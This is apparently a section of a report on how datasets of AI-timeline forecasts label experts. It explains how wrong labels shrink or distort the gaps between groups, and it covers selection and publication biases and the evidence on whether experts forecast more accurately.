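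Murphy and colleagues report that respondents to the 2016 survey tended to have fewer citations and less time in the field, and that these traits went with more optimistic views on when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. If optimistic means earlier, the survey's dates were probably somewhat earlier than they would have been if everyone had replied. In the 2023 survey, authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, at 69% of the average rate for everyone contacted. But without a clear link between citations and dates, this may not have changed the result much.

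Seniority made little difference to opinions about risk as well. These are the percentages of respondents in 2023 who saw at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction:

| Respondents | Saw at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| At least 10 years in their current field | 51% |
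| At least 20 years in their current field | 48% |

Citation counts were barely related to how worried people were here, but people with long careers were somewhat less worried. A dataset compiler who defined expertise by years of experience would therefore report slightly less concern than one who defined it by citations. Neither comparison shows whether senior researchers make more accurate forecasts.

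### The comparison with climate science

Climate scientists have also debated whose opinions should count, and several studies report agreement about human-caused warming by how much relevant work people have published. A 2009 survey of more than 3,000 earth scientists by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. About 82% of all respondents said yes. Among climate science specialists who had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change, 75 out of 77 (97%) did. A 2016 review of several such studies by John Cook and colleagues found that agreement rose with expertise in climate science.

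This method has an advantage over a single expert label because readers can see the result under both a broad and a narrow definition and decide which group's predictions to consider.

Authors at AI conferences are more like the wider group of earth scientists than the 77 climate specialists, who had published on the subject of the question. AI authors mostly publish on how to build, train and test AI systems, and seldom on when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would be developed.

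People who had thought more about the subject gave different answers on at least one question. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 9% among respondents who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it only a little. The median was 5% in both universities and industry, so how much people had thought about the question seems to have mattered more than where they worked.

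The people who had thought about the subject most may be better informed, but they may also have started thinking about it because they were already worried, as the survey's organisers point out. Critics can make a similar argument about climate scientists, but other people can check the evidence for human-caused warming against temperature records and atmospheric measurements. Nobody can yet check a predicted date for human-level AI in that way.

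AI researchers could still report their results the same way, with one figure for all authors and another for those who have published on the pace of AI progress. The second group would be small. In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, the 77 specialists made up about 2.4% of respondents, and the same share of the 1,580 people in the latest AI Impacts survey would be about 39.

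## Can forecasters or their peers say who is an expert?

AI Impacts had to ask its respondents how much thought they had given to when human-level AI will arrive, because a publication list can't show this. Forecasters can also describe their current work, which helps if they have changed fields since their last paper or their employer doesn't publish its research. Self-description may be the only evidence a compiler has about a forecaster like the pseudonymous account owner in jessicata's round-up, who claims to work in the AI industry.

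### Pew's two questions

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, combined public records with people's own answers in a 2024 survey of 1,013 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts' views with those of 5,410 American adults.

According to the methodology published with the results, the Pew Research Center found its experts by listing the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, leaving out people who lived outside the United States. The conferences included NeurIPS, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and a conference on government policy and law at the University of Missouri. The list had 8,377 names, and the researchers found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

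The survey opened with two screening questions:

1. Does your work or research relate in any way to AI, machine learning or related topics?
2. Do you currently live in the United States?

Anyone who answered no to either question, or refused to answer, could not continue. This removed only 29 people, about one for every 35 who completed the survey.

That small number could mean that the conference list was accurate or that the first question was too easy to pass. A hospital manager who had bought a scheduling program and talked about it at a healthcare conference could truthfully say that their work related to AI. Respondents also had a small reason to say yes, because Pew offered a $25 gift card to those who completed the survey. Readers would have learned more if Pew had asked respondents what share of their working time they spent on AI, and on which part of it.

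Pew intended its definition of an expert to be broad. Brian Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence* that the experts include people who work on the business uses, social effects and ethics of AI. He adds that their answers represent only the people who responded, because nobody has definitive figures on who AI experts are.

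The balance of men and women among the experts affects the results. McClain and colleagues report that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The figure was 63% for male experts and 36% for female experts, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

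Some of Pew's questions were also outside the field that qualified the experts for the survey. For example, 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. As with Walsh's question about occupations at risk, people who know about AI don't necessarily know about the work. Murphy and colleagues instead criticize Pew for asking for opinions without defining measurable outcomes, which means nobody will be able to score most of the answers.

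### Why people overrate their own knowledge

Pew asked people what they do. Asking how much they know is riskier, because people sometimes claim knowledge they can't possibly have. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) studied this by asking people about things that don't exist.

Their first two studies covered personal finance. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim to know invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. In the next study, the effect was specific to the subject, so people who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology, for instance, overclaimed in biology in particular.

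The people who overclaimed seem mostly to have believed that they recognised the items, rather than to have been trying to impress the researchers. When Atir and colleagues warned participants in the third study that some of the items were fictitious, those who rated their own knowledge highly still overclaimed more than others. The best evidence that feeling like an expert causes overclaiming comes from the last study, in which the researchers raised people's opinion of their own knowledge of geography. These people then claimed to be familiar with places that don't exist. According to the British Psychological Society, people who feel like experts are biased towards interpreting a vague sense of familiarity as a sign that they have seen the item before.

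*Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) reports that true experts are less likely to overclaim, while people who see themselves as experts are more likely to. A survey of AI forecasters could use this finding by asking respondents which of ten benchmarks they know, two of them invented. The organisers would then have reason to doubt the other claims of anyone who claimed to know the invented ones.

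Self-ratings also mean different things in different groups. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* describes a test of research methods for which participants rated themselves as an expert, "sort of" an expert or no expert. These are their scores, grouped by the subject of their first degree:

| First degree | Expert | Sort of expert | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 92% | 88% | 86% |
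| Biology | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Psychology | 79% | 70% | 58% |

Within each group, people who rated themselves higher did better. But people with a methods degree who said they were not experts scored higher than the self-described experts in the other two groups. They may have rated themselves low because they were comparing themselves with more skilled colleagues. For the same reason, an engineer at a leading AI laboratory could claim less expertise than a consultant whose clients know nothing about AI.

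Self-ratings also differ between disciplines. In *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, psychologists put their knowledge of their own discipline at 29% on average, and physicists put theirs at 13%. The difference between experts and novices was smaller, at 26% against 16%. A compiler who set one threshold for self-rated knowledge across economists, computer scientists and philosophers could therefore favour forecasters from disciplines whose members are more confident.

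### Recommendations from colleagues

Colleagues may know about work that never appears in public. The organisers of LEAP let the people they had invited recommend others, which led to 172 further invitations. To stay on the panel, a recommended person had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- They met the requirements for one of LEAP's other lists.
- They had more than 1,000 academic citations.
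- They were a PhD student or postgraduate researcher with more than 300 citations.

Murphy and colleagues report that these conditions excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled. The rest had an average of 11.6 years of experience, and 75% had a postgraduate degree. Their experience and education were similar to those of LEAP's panel as a whole.

People recommended by a panel's members can be as qualified as the panel but hold a different range of views. People mostly recommend those they know, and they often know people who think as they do. Suppose 20 members of a 100-person panel belong to a close community that expects human-level AI soon. Each of them recommends two new people from the community. Half of the other 80 members recommend one new person each, all from outside it. If everyone accepts, the panel grows to 180 people, of whom 60 belong to the community. The community's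 share rises from 20% to 33%, even if every new member has thousands of citations.

If both groups had made recommendations at the same rate, the community's share would have stayed at 20%. But referrals would then preserve any imbalance already in the panel. This is a concern for LEAP, whose respondents already included a disproportionate number of people with ties to effective altruism. The organisers' weighting corrects for those ties and for traits such as age, gender and employment at a top laboratory, but it can't correct for a shared opinion that nobody recorded, such as doubt that language models can ever reach human-level AI.

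Nominations of experts can also be lopsided by gender. In a study of forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked participants to name people they considered experts on the reef, and people who weren't considered experts but might have some insight. Participants nominated men as experts 85 times and women 37 times. In the second group, men received 37 nominations and women 31. Hemming and colleagues had no figures on how many men and women work in marine ecology, so they couldn't tell whether this reflected bias or the make-up of the field. On average, the women's forecasts were slightly more accurate than the men's and much less overconfident.

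### Public reputation

Recruiting by reputation can bring in prominent people whom a search of recent papers would miss. LEAP's organisers invited everyone on TIME magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024, and 12 of them joined the panel. The organisers then assigned these 12 to the same four categories as everyone else, so the results by category don't show their forecasts separately. Influence also differs from knowledge, since people can influence AI by funding or regulating it.

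The best-known list that sorts public figures by expertise in AI is probably the one attached to a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* tags each signatory as one of the "AI Scientists" or one of the "Other Notable Figures". These are some of the tags:

| Signatory | Position given on the list | Tag |
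|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | AI Scientists |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | AI Scientists |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Other Notable Figures |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Other Notable Figures |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | AI Scientists |
| Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer, Microsoft | Other Notable Figures |
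| Martin Hellman | Emeritus professor of electrical engineering, Stanford | Other Notable Figures |

The Center seems to have tagged signatories as scientists if they had done scientific research on AI. The tags don't follow job titles, since only two of the three chief executives of leading laboratories who signed are tagged as scientists. They don't follow general scientific fame either, since Hellman is not tagged as a scientist despite winning the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The test is sensible, but the page doesn't state it, so a reader who disagrees about Murati or Scott has no rule to check the tag against.

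According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact. This confirms that the person signed, but not that the tag is accurate. The press release also groups Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as heads of top AI laboratories. A compiler who copied the tags into a prediction dataset would count Altman's forecasts as non-expert, while one who used the press release might count all three men as experts.

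### Do ratings match performance?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether people whose peers regard them as experts give more accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 professionals in fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. Participants first described their training and experience to one another. They then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer questions about the workshop's topic.

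Each group answered five to ten factual questions, such as the results of experiments not yet published, then discussed their answers and answered again. Burgman and colleagues measured each person's average error and calculated its correlation with the ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. In the last two columns, a negative number means that people with higher ratings made smaller errors.

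| Workshop | People compared | Self-rating and peer rating | Peer rating and error, before discussion | Peer rating and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.68 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
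| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

People's ratings of themselves closely matched their peers' ratings of them, but the two were not always independent. In some workshops, most participants had never met and rated each other based on introductions of about a minute, so both ratings drew on the same facts. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience in all six workshops. A peer rating may therefore add little information to what is already in a forecaster's CV.

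None of the correlations with error was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to performance. But the groups were small, and with 20 people a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to reach significance. In nine of the 12 correlations, better-regarded people tended to be more accurate. A rough calculation that pools the six workshops gives an average correlation of about −0.19 both before and after discussion, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to just above zero. Peer ratings may well be somewhat informative about accuracy, but a correlation of that size would account for less than 4% of the differences in accuracy between people, which is far too little for choosing individuals.

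Burgman and colleagues compared accuracy only with peer ratings, but Hemming and colleagues tested self-ratings. Hemming and colleagues' questions were also closer to AI forecasting, because they asked about the future state of the reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The 76 participants rated their own knowledge of five topics, and these ratings had no significant relationship with accuracy on any of them. The 13 participants whom colleagues had named as experts may have done slightly better than the six named as non-experts, but the groups were too small to be sure. Nobody had nominated the most accurate participants.

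No comparable test exists for predictions of human-level AI. AI researchers might judge one another better than ecologists do, but the lack of feedback on long-range forecasts makes that less likely.

### Finding people whom records miss

Forecasters and their peers are more useful for finding candidates than for deciding who is an expert. A colleague can point out an engineer who has never published but has trained several leading models. The compiler can then look for evidence beyond the engineer's reputation, such as a company crediting them with work on those models. For an independent theorist of general AI, someone outside the theorist's community could read their work on timelines and judge whether it shows knowledge of the evidence and the main competing views.

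The second check has to suit the people the first was meant to find. The unpublished engineer would fail both of LEAP's citation thresholds and could join the panel only by qualifying for another list, such as the one for industry.

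## How far do wrong labels distort a comparison?

Every proxy puts some people in the wrong group. Classifying people by employer can count a recruiter as an expert, and a citation threshold can exclude an engineer who has trained several leading models. Mistakes that are unrelated to people's predictions make the two groups look more alike than they are, and anyone who knows how many labels are wrong can calculate by how much. But if the mistakes are related to the predictions, groups that agree can appear to differ.

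### The attenuation factor

Suppose someone compiling a dataset compares the average dates that experts and non-experts give for human-level AI. Let p be the share of labelled experts who really are experts, and q the share of labelled non-experts who really are non-experts.

Assume also that the errors are non-differential, meaning that once a person's true status is known, the label has no further connection with the prediction. The experts whom the compiler missed then give the same dates on average as the experts whom the compiler found, and the same goes for non-experts. If E is the true experts' average date and N is the true non-experts' average date, each labelled group is a mixture of the two:

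labelled experts' average = pE + (1 − p)N

labelled non-experts' average = (1 − q)E + qN

Subtracting the non-experts' average from the experts' gives the gap that the compiler will observe:

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × (E − N)

The multiplier p + q − 1 is the attenuation factor, the fraction of the true gap that appears in the measured gap. With perfect labels it is 1. If the compiler assigned labels by tossing a coin, p and q would add up to 1, and the measured gap would be zero on average, however far apart the true groups were.

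Bross (1954) examined how misclassification affects the usual significance tests on two-by-two tables, such as a table of experts and non-experts against early and late predictions. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, studied the same mistake in regression, where it makes the estimated effect of belonging to a group too small. Hausman has called the general tendency of estimates to come out smaller than expected the "Iron Law of Econometrics" (*Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, 2001).

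*Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (Negi and Negi, 2022) shows that the factor also applies to changes over time. Suppose the true experts in a panel move their predicted dates ten years earlier between two rounds while the non-experts keep theirs. With a factor of 0.6, the experts would appear to have moved their dates only six years more than the non-experts.

### An example with 95 people

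A hypothetical dataset about the size of the MIRI collection contains 60 experts and 35 non-experts. Its compiler labels 80% of each group correctly.

| | Labelled expert | Labelled non-expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True experts | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| True non-experts | 7 | 28 | 35 |
| Total | 55 | 40 | 95 |

Here p is 48/55, or 87%, and q is 28/40, or 70%, so the attenuation factor is 0.57. If the experts' true average is 2040 and the non-experts' is 2060, the labelled groups will average about 2042.5 and 2054, which shrinks the gap from 20 years to about 11.5.

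Neither p nor q equals the 80% accuracy of the labelling. Accuracy describes what happens to each true group, whereas p and q describe who ends up in each labelled group. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, derived a formula that connects the two, for comparisons such as heart disease among smokers and non-smokers when researchers have recorded some smokers as non-smokers. When the disease records are accurate, it can be written for forecasters like this:

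factor = (true experts × true non-experts) ÷ (labelled experts × labelled non-experts) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of experts labelled correctly and b is the share of non-experts labelled correctly. For the 95 people, this is (60 × 35) ÷ (55 × 40) × 0.6, which again gives 0.57.

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap 0.57 times as large takes about 1/0.57², or three, times as many people. Suppose the dates within each true group have a standard deviation of 26 years, close to what Armstrong and his co-authors reported for the MIRI predictions. A test on 95 people would then find the 20-year gap statistically significant about 95% of the time with correct labels, but only about 52% of the time with these labels. Getting back to 95% would take roughly 300 people.

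Gullen and colleagues found that non-differential errors never make a gap between two groups larger. If the error rates are all below 50%, the observed gap also has the same direction as the true one, apart from sampling variation. A significant difference between experts and non-experts is therefore still evidence of a real one. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that none exists, because wrong labels may have hidden the gap.

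Armstrong and Sotala reported little difference between experts and non-experts when they apparently used the wrong column. If only the ten or so labels that Grace found obviously dubious were wrong, spread evenly across the two groups, the measured gap would be about 0.79 times the true one, and a 20-year gap would still have appeared as 16 years. If the 30 entries she doubted for other reasons were wrong too, the factor would be about 0.16, and the same gap would have shrunk to three years. The obvious errors are therefore too few to explain how a large gap could have disappeared, unless many of the other doubtful labels were also wrong or the errors were related to the predictions.

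### When experts are rare

Wrong labels distort a comparison more when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose an open forecasting platform has 1,000 people, 50 of them experts, and a compiler labels 90% of each group correctly. The compiler labels 45 of the experts as experts, but also 95 of the 950 non-experts. Fewer than a third of those 140 people are experts, and the factor falls to about 0.32. A 20-year gap would appear to be about six years, even though the labelling is more accurate than in the example with 95 people.

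A stricter rule can reduce the distortion, even if it misses many experts. The table compares the two examples with a rule that misses 25 of the 50 experts but labels only 19 non-experts as experts.

| Dataset and labelling | p | q | Factor | A 20-year gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 experts and 35 non-experts, 80% of each correct | 87% | 70% | 0.57 | 11.5 years |
| 50 experts and 950 non-experts, 90% of each correct | 32% | 99% | 0.32 | 6.3 years |
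| 50 experts and 950 non-experts, 50% of experts and 98% of non-experts correct | 57% | 97% | 0.54 | 10.8 years |

Missing half of the experts barely changes the non-experts' average, because they are only 25 people among more than 900. However, the strict rule doesn't make the gap easier to detect. It leaves only 44 labelled experts, so their average is less certain, and in this example that almost exactly cancels the benefit of a larger measured gap. The strict rule is still better for estimating how far apart the groups are.

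Collecting more forecasts reduces random variation but not the bias. If the compiler used the same labelling method on 100,000 people from the same population, the factor would still be 0.32.

### Shares, medians and more than two groups

The attenuation factor also applies to the gap between the shares of experts and non-experts who predict AI by a given date. If 50% of true experts and 30% of true non-experts expect human-level AI by 2040, the true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 11.5 points with the labels from the 95-person example. On a graph of both groups' shares over time, the vertical distance between the curves shrinks by the same proportion in every year.

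This rule doesn't apply to medians, which most surveys of AI researchers report. Suppose everyone predicts either 2030 or 2060, and 70% of experts and 30% of non-experts choose 2030. The true medians are then 2030 for experts and 2060 for non-experts. With the same labels, 65% of the people labelled experts and 42% of those labelled non-experts choose 2030, so the medians and the 30-year gap between them don't change.

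Now suppose only 52% of experts choose 2030. Their true median is still 2030, but among labelled experts the share falls to 49%. Both labelled groups then have a median of 2060, and the gap disappears. As long as p and q add up to more than 1, non-differential errors can't widen or reverse a gap between two medians, but they can shrink it by any amount, or leave it unchanged. Grace found that the medians for AGI researchers and other AI researchers were 18 years apart, and dividing those 18 years by an attenuation factor would not recover the true gap.

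Coders can mislabel people and also misread their predictions. Gullen and colleagues worked out the combined effect when the two kinds of error are independent. If half of the people are experts, and the coder mislabels 10% of each group and misreads 10% of the answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement implies AI by 2050, the measured difference between the groups will on average be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, of the true difference.

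Random mistakes in a recorded year do less harm, since some will be too early and others too late. Hausman explains that such errors in an outcome leave the estimate unbiased but make it less precise. Random mistakes in yes-or-no answers, however, shrink the gap between the groups, because the group with more yeses has more that can be misread as noes, and the other group has more noes that can be misread as yeses.

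With more than two groups, even non-differential errors can widen a gap. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a paper on guessing people's demographic group from their names, explains that mislabelled people pull a group's average towards the averages of the groups they really belong to. Suppose AGI researchers predict 2035 on average, other AI researchers 2050 and people outside the field 2100. If a fifth of those labelled as other AI researchers are really outsiders, that group's average rises to 2060, and the measured gap between the two groups of researchers grows from 15 years to 25. Gullen and colleagues thought their reassuring results would probably extend to classifications with more than two categories, but that isn't guaranteed for a comparison between two groups out of three or four.

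### Errors that depend on the prediction

Differential error is misclassification that depends on what a person predicted. For example, a dataset might contain ten experts and ten non-experts. In each group, five people predict 2030 and five predict 2060, so both groups average 2045. A compiler who thinks early dates are unserious then labels three of the experts who predicted 2030 as non-experts.

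| | Predict 2030 | Predict 2060 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled experts | 2 | 5 | 2051 |
| Labelled non-experts | 8 | 5 | 2042 |

The experts now appear to expect AI about ten years later than everyone else. Only three of the 20 labels are wrong, and all seven people labelled as experts are experts, so checking the expert group alone would not reveal any of the mistakes.

The same three errors can also reverse a real difference. If all ten experts had given dates ten years earlier, their true average would be 2035, ten years before the non-experts'. Labelling the same three experts, who gave the earliest dates, as non-experts would make the labelled experts' average about two years later than the labelled non-experts'.

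Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an exact formula for this kind of distortion. When the only mistakes are missed experts, it becomes:

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap + w × (found experts' average − missed experts' average)

The weight w is pm + (1 − q)(1 − m), where m is the share of experts the compiler missed. In the example with no true gap, w is 0.46 and the found experts' average is 21.4 years later than the missed experts', which produces an apparent gap of 9.9 years between the labelled groups. The weight is larger than the 30% of experts who were missed because each missed expert affects both groups' averages. Moving the three early dates from the expert group to the non-expert group makes the labelled experts' average 6.4 years later and the labelled non-experts' average 3.5 years earlier.

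Farahat measured this distortion in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings, using a language model to label which jobs were remote. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs. Within comparable groups of postings, the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it found. Remote jobs therefore seemed to pay about 9% more than other jobs, when the corrected figure was about 15%. When Farahat kept the number of missed jobs the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared, so most of the bias came from which jobs the model had missed.

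The model's errors were related to pay only because it tended to miss postings that mentioned remote work just once in a long description, and longer descriptions were usually for better-paid jobs. Someone compiling AI predictions could make a similar mistake, without any prejudice about dates, by judging who is an expert from the same articles that contain the predictions. Anything in an article that affects the label, such as a technical style or a confident tone, may also be related to the predicted date.

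The label "futurist" in the MIRI dataset may have had this problem, since Grace suspected it depended partly on confidence about futuristic technology. For predictions since 2000, the medians for futurists and "others" were about 70 years apart.

Sorting alone can create a gap between two groups' medians. Suppose 12 people outside AI research predict dates ten years apart, from 2025 to 2135. If the coder calls the six with the earliest dates futurists and the rest "others", the medians will be 2050 and 2110, and the 60-year gap will come entirely from the sorting. A coder is unlikely to sort people so perfectly by date, and futurists may really expect AI sooner than other outsiders. But the MIRI gap can't show that they do, because the labels may depend partly on the same optimism that produced the dates.

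Differential errors can also make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, so a reader can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the published one. Correcting for them requires checking people in both labelled groups, as a later section explains.

### Optimists who become experts

Some distortions would remain even if every label were correct. For example, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's view as a product of knowledge and other factors, such as general optimism. It concludes that experts probably expect AI earlier than randomly chosen people would if they were equally well informed.

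Self-selection can bias a group's forecasts even if people are right on average. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2060, and 1,000 people's guesses form a bell curve around that year with a standard deviation of 20 years. If the 100 people with the earliest dates go into AGI research, they will predict 2025 on average, which is 35 years too early. The other 900 will average 2064, only four years too late. The smaller group's average is further off, as AI Impacts argues it should be.

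The average of all 1,000 guesses is still correct, but a dataset that takes too many predictions from the optimists will have a skewed average. If half of its predictions came from the 100 AGI researchers, the overall average would be about 2044. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and that about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

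Based on the differences between groups, AI Impacts suggests that selection probably accounts for at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and for several more decades between AI researchers and people outside the field. This limit assumes that no important effect works in the opposite direction. If working on AGI taught people about obstacles and made their forecasts ten years later, selection could have made those forecasts 30 years earlier and still left a gap of 20 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could move forecasts in either direction, so two decades is a plausible size for the selection effect but not a firm limit.

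If a compiler removes wrong labels from a comparison of AGI researchers with other people, the gap between the two groups will usually grow, and a reader could mistake the whole gap for the effect of knowledge.

### People who choose to speak

Collections of statements include only people who chose to speak. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people tend to state views they think others don't share, which favours both very early and very late dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years also has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, which further favours early dates.

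Searches for predictions can also miss those with later dates. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by passing for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029. Kapor bet that none would. An earlier version of the MIRI dataset included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's.

Sometimes a dataset misses predictions because people never state them. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the other five won't. If each date is the middle of its decade, all ten predictions average 2050, but the five in the dataset average 2025.

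Surveys should suffer less from these effects, since people usually agree to take part before they see the questions. These are the results behind AI Impacts' comparison of surveys with public statements:

| Survey | Main respondents | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
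| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | Others and futurists | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

AI Impacts reported an overall difference of about a decade between surveys and statements, but the evidence for it is weak. The largest difference, from the Bainbridge survey, depends on an uncertain median for statements by people outside the field. If that median were 2101 instead of 2062, the survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements. Without this survey, the three remaining differences average about five years. AI Impacts also counted the Kruel interviews as both surveys and statements, so they appear on both sides of the comparison.

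Another problem is that the dates recorded for the statements are upper limits, whereas many of the survey dates are direct estimates. If AI Impacts had known when the speakers really expected AI, the difference from the surveys would probably have been larger.

Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* made a similar comparison using a 1973 poll of 63 experts by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Twenty chose 50 years as the time until AI would match an adult human, and 26 chose more than 50. Sotala thought these experts looked much more pessimistic than those who had volunteered predictions, but noted that this was a single data point. AI Impacts objected that most of the volunteered predictions came from recent decades, so the comparison mixed the effect of volunteering with that of time. It added that the few very early statements tended to be more optimistic than later ones,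 so limiting the comparison to the early period would probably have made the difference larger.

If publicly stated dates were ten years too early in both groups, the gap between experts and non-experts would still be correct. The gap is misleading when this bias is larger in one group. For example, journalists may ask well-known researchers for a date whatever they believe, while an outsider may get attention only by saying something surprising. The non-experts' dates would then be too early by more than the experts', even if everyone were labelled correctly.

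### Groups that predicted in different years

Two groups can also appear to disagree because they spoke at different times. In the MIRI dataset, the median pre-2000 prediction was 1988 among the seven AI researchers and 2031 among the eight futurists. About 70% of these researchers predicted AI before any of the futurists did. AI Impacts notes that many of the researchers spoke very early in the period, and that people tend to predict AI a similar number of years ahead whenever they are asked.

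Timing probably doesn't explain the whole 43-year difference. It could only if a typical researcher in the group had made predictions about 43 years before a typical futurist, a gap almost as long as the entire period from 1950 to 2000.

Counting years ahead, as Armstrong did, removes much of this problem. Across the MIRI data, the number of years ahead correlated only weakly (0.13) with the year of the prediction. But all six predictions made before 1980 were below the dataset's median of 30 years ahead. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so this measure may not be fair to the earliest forecasts either.

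Measuring predictions in years ahead can also create a gap between people who agree. If an expert in 2005 and a non-expert in 2015 both predict AI in 2045, one is looking 40 years ahead and the other 30. The safest comparison uses people who answered at about the same time, because opinions can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Comparing experts from the 2022 round with non-experts surveyed a year later could therefore show a gap of that size even if the two groups agreed with each other in both years.

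## Do the people these labels pick out forecast better?

Researchers can use correct labels to show that experts and non-experts expect human-level AI at different times, but they have to compare forecasts with outcomes to learn which group is right. They have done this for political events, behavioural experiments and, more recently, a small set of questions about AI. In each case, informed people were clearly more accurate than the general public or students, but finer distinctions among informed people seldom made much difference to accuracy.

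### Evidence from politics and economics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock described the best-known test in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Questions typically offered three outcomes, such as growth rising, falling or staying about the same, and people gave a probability for each. Tetlock asked them about the regions and subjects they specialised in and about others they knew only as well-read outsiders. Specialists were barely more accurate than people forecasting outside their specialism.

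Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. The experts journalists consulted most also tended to be more overconfident, so labeling forecasters by reputation may favor overconfident ones. Political forecasters get little of the feedback that builds skill, so specialists might do better on short-range AI questions, where answers arrive sooner.

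DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested several academic proxies for expertise. In their experiment, online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under different payments and other incentives. The researchers showed 208 academics a few of the results and asked them to predict the average score in 15 other versions of the task. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with this kind of setting did not correlate with accuracy. With 208 forecasters, a correlation of about 0.14 would have been statistically significant, so the study is unlikely to have missed a strong relationship.

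In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the academics as a group predicted the true scores more closely than the non-experts, who included students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions. The two measures can easily give different results. Suppose three AI milestones arrive in 2028, 2030 and 2032. Someone who predicted 2029, 2031 and 2033 was off by one year each time, and one who predicted 2048, 2050 and 2052 was off by 20 years, but both got the order right. A claim that experts forecast better is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

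In this study, academics tended to make smaller errors than non-academics, but more distinguished academics were no more accurate than less distinguished ones. Similarly, published AI researchers might forecast better than people who have never worked on AI, but raising a citation threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 might not select better forecasters.

The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Comparing groups by their averages can therefore mislead, because a large group gains more from averaging than a small one. Suppose nine AI experts are each typically 10 years out, 400 members of the public are each typically 20 years out, and everyone's errors are independent. The experts' average will typically be about 3.3 years out (10/√9) and the public's one year out (20/√400). The public would seem to forecast better, although each member is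 typically half as accurate as an expert. Real errors are partly shared, because people read the same news, and averaging cannot remove the shared part. Even so, a fair comparison should score individuals or use groups of equal size.

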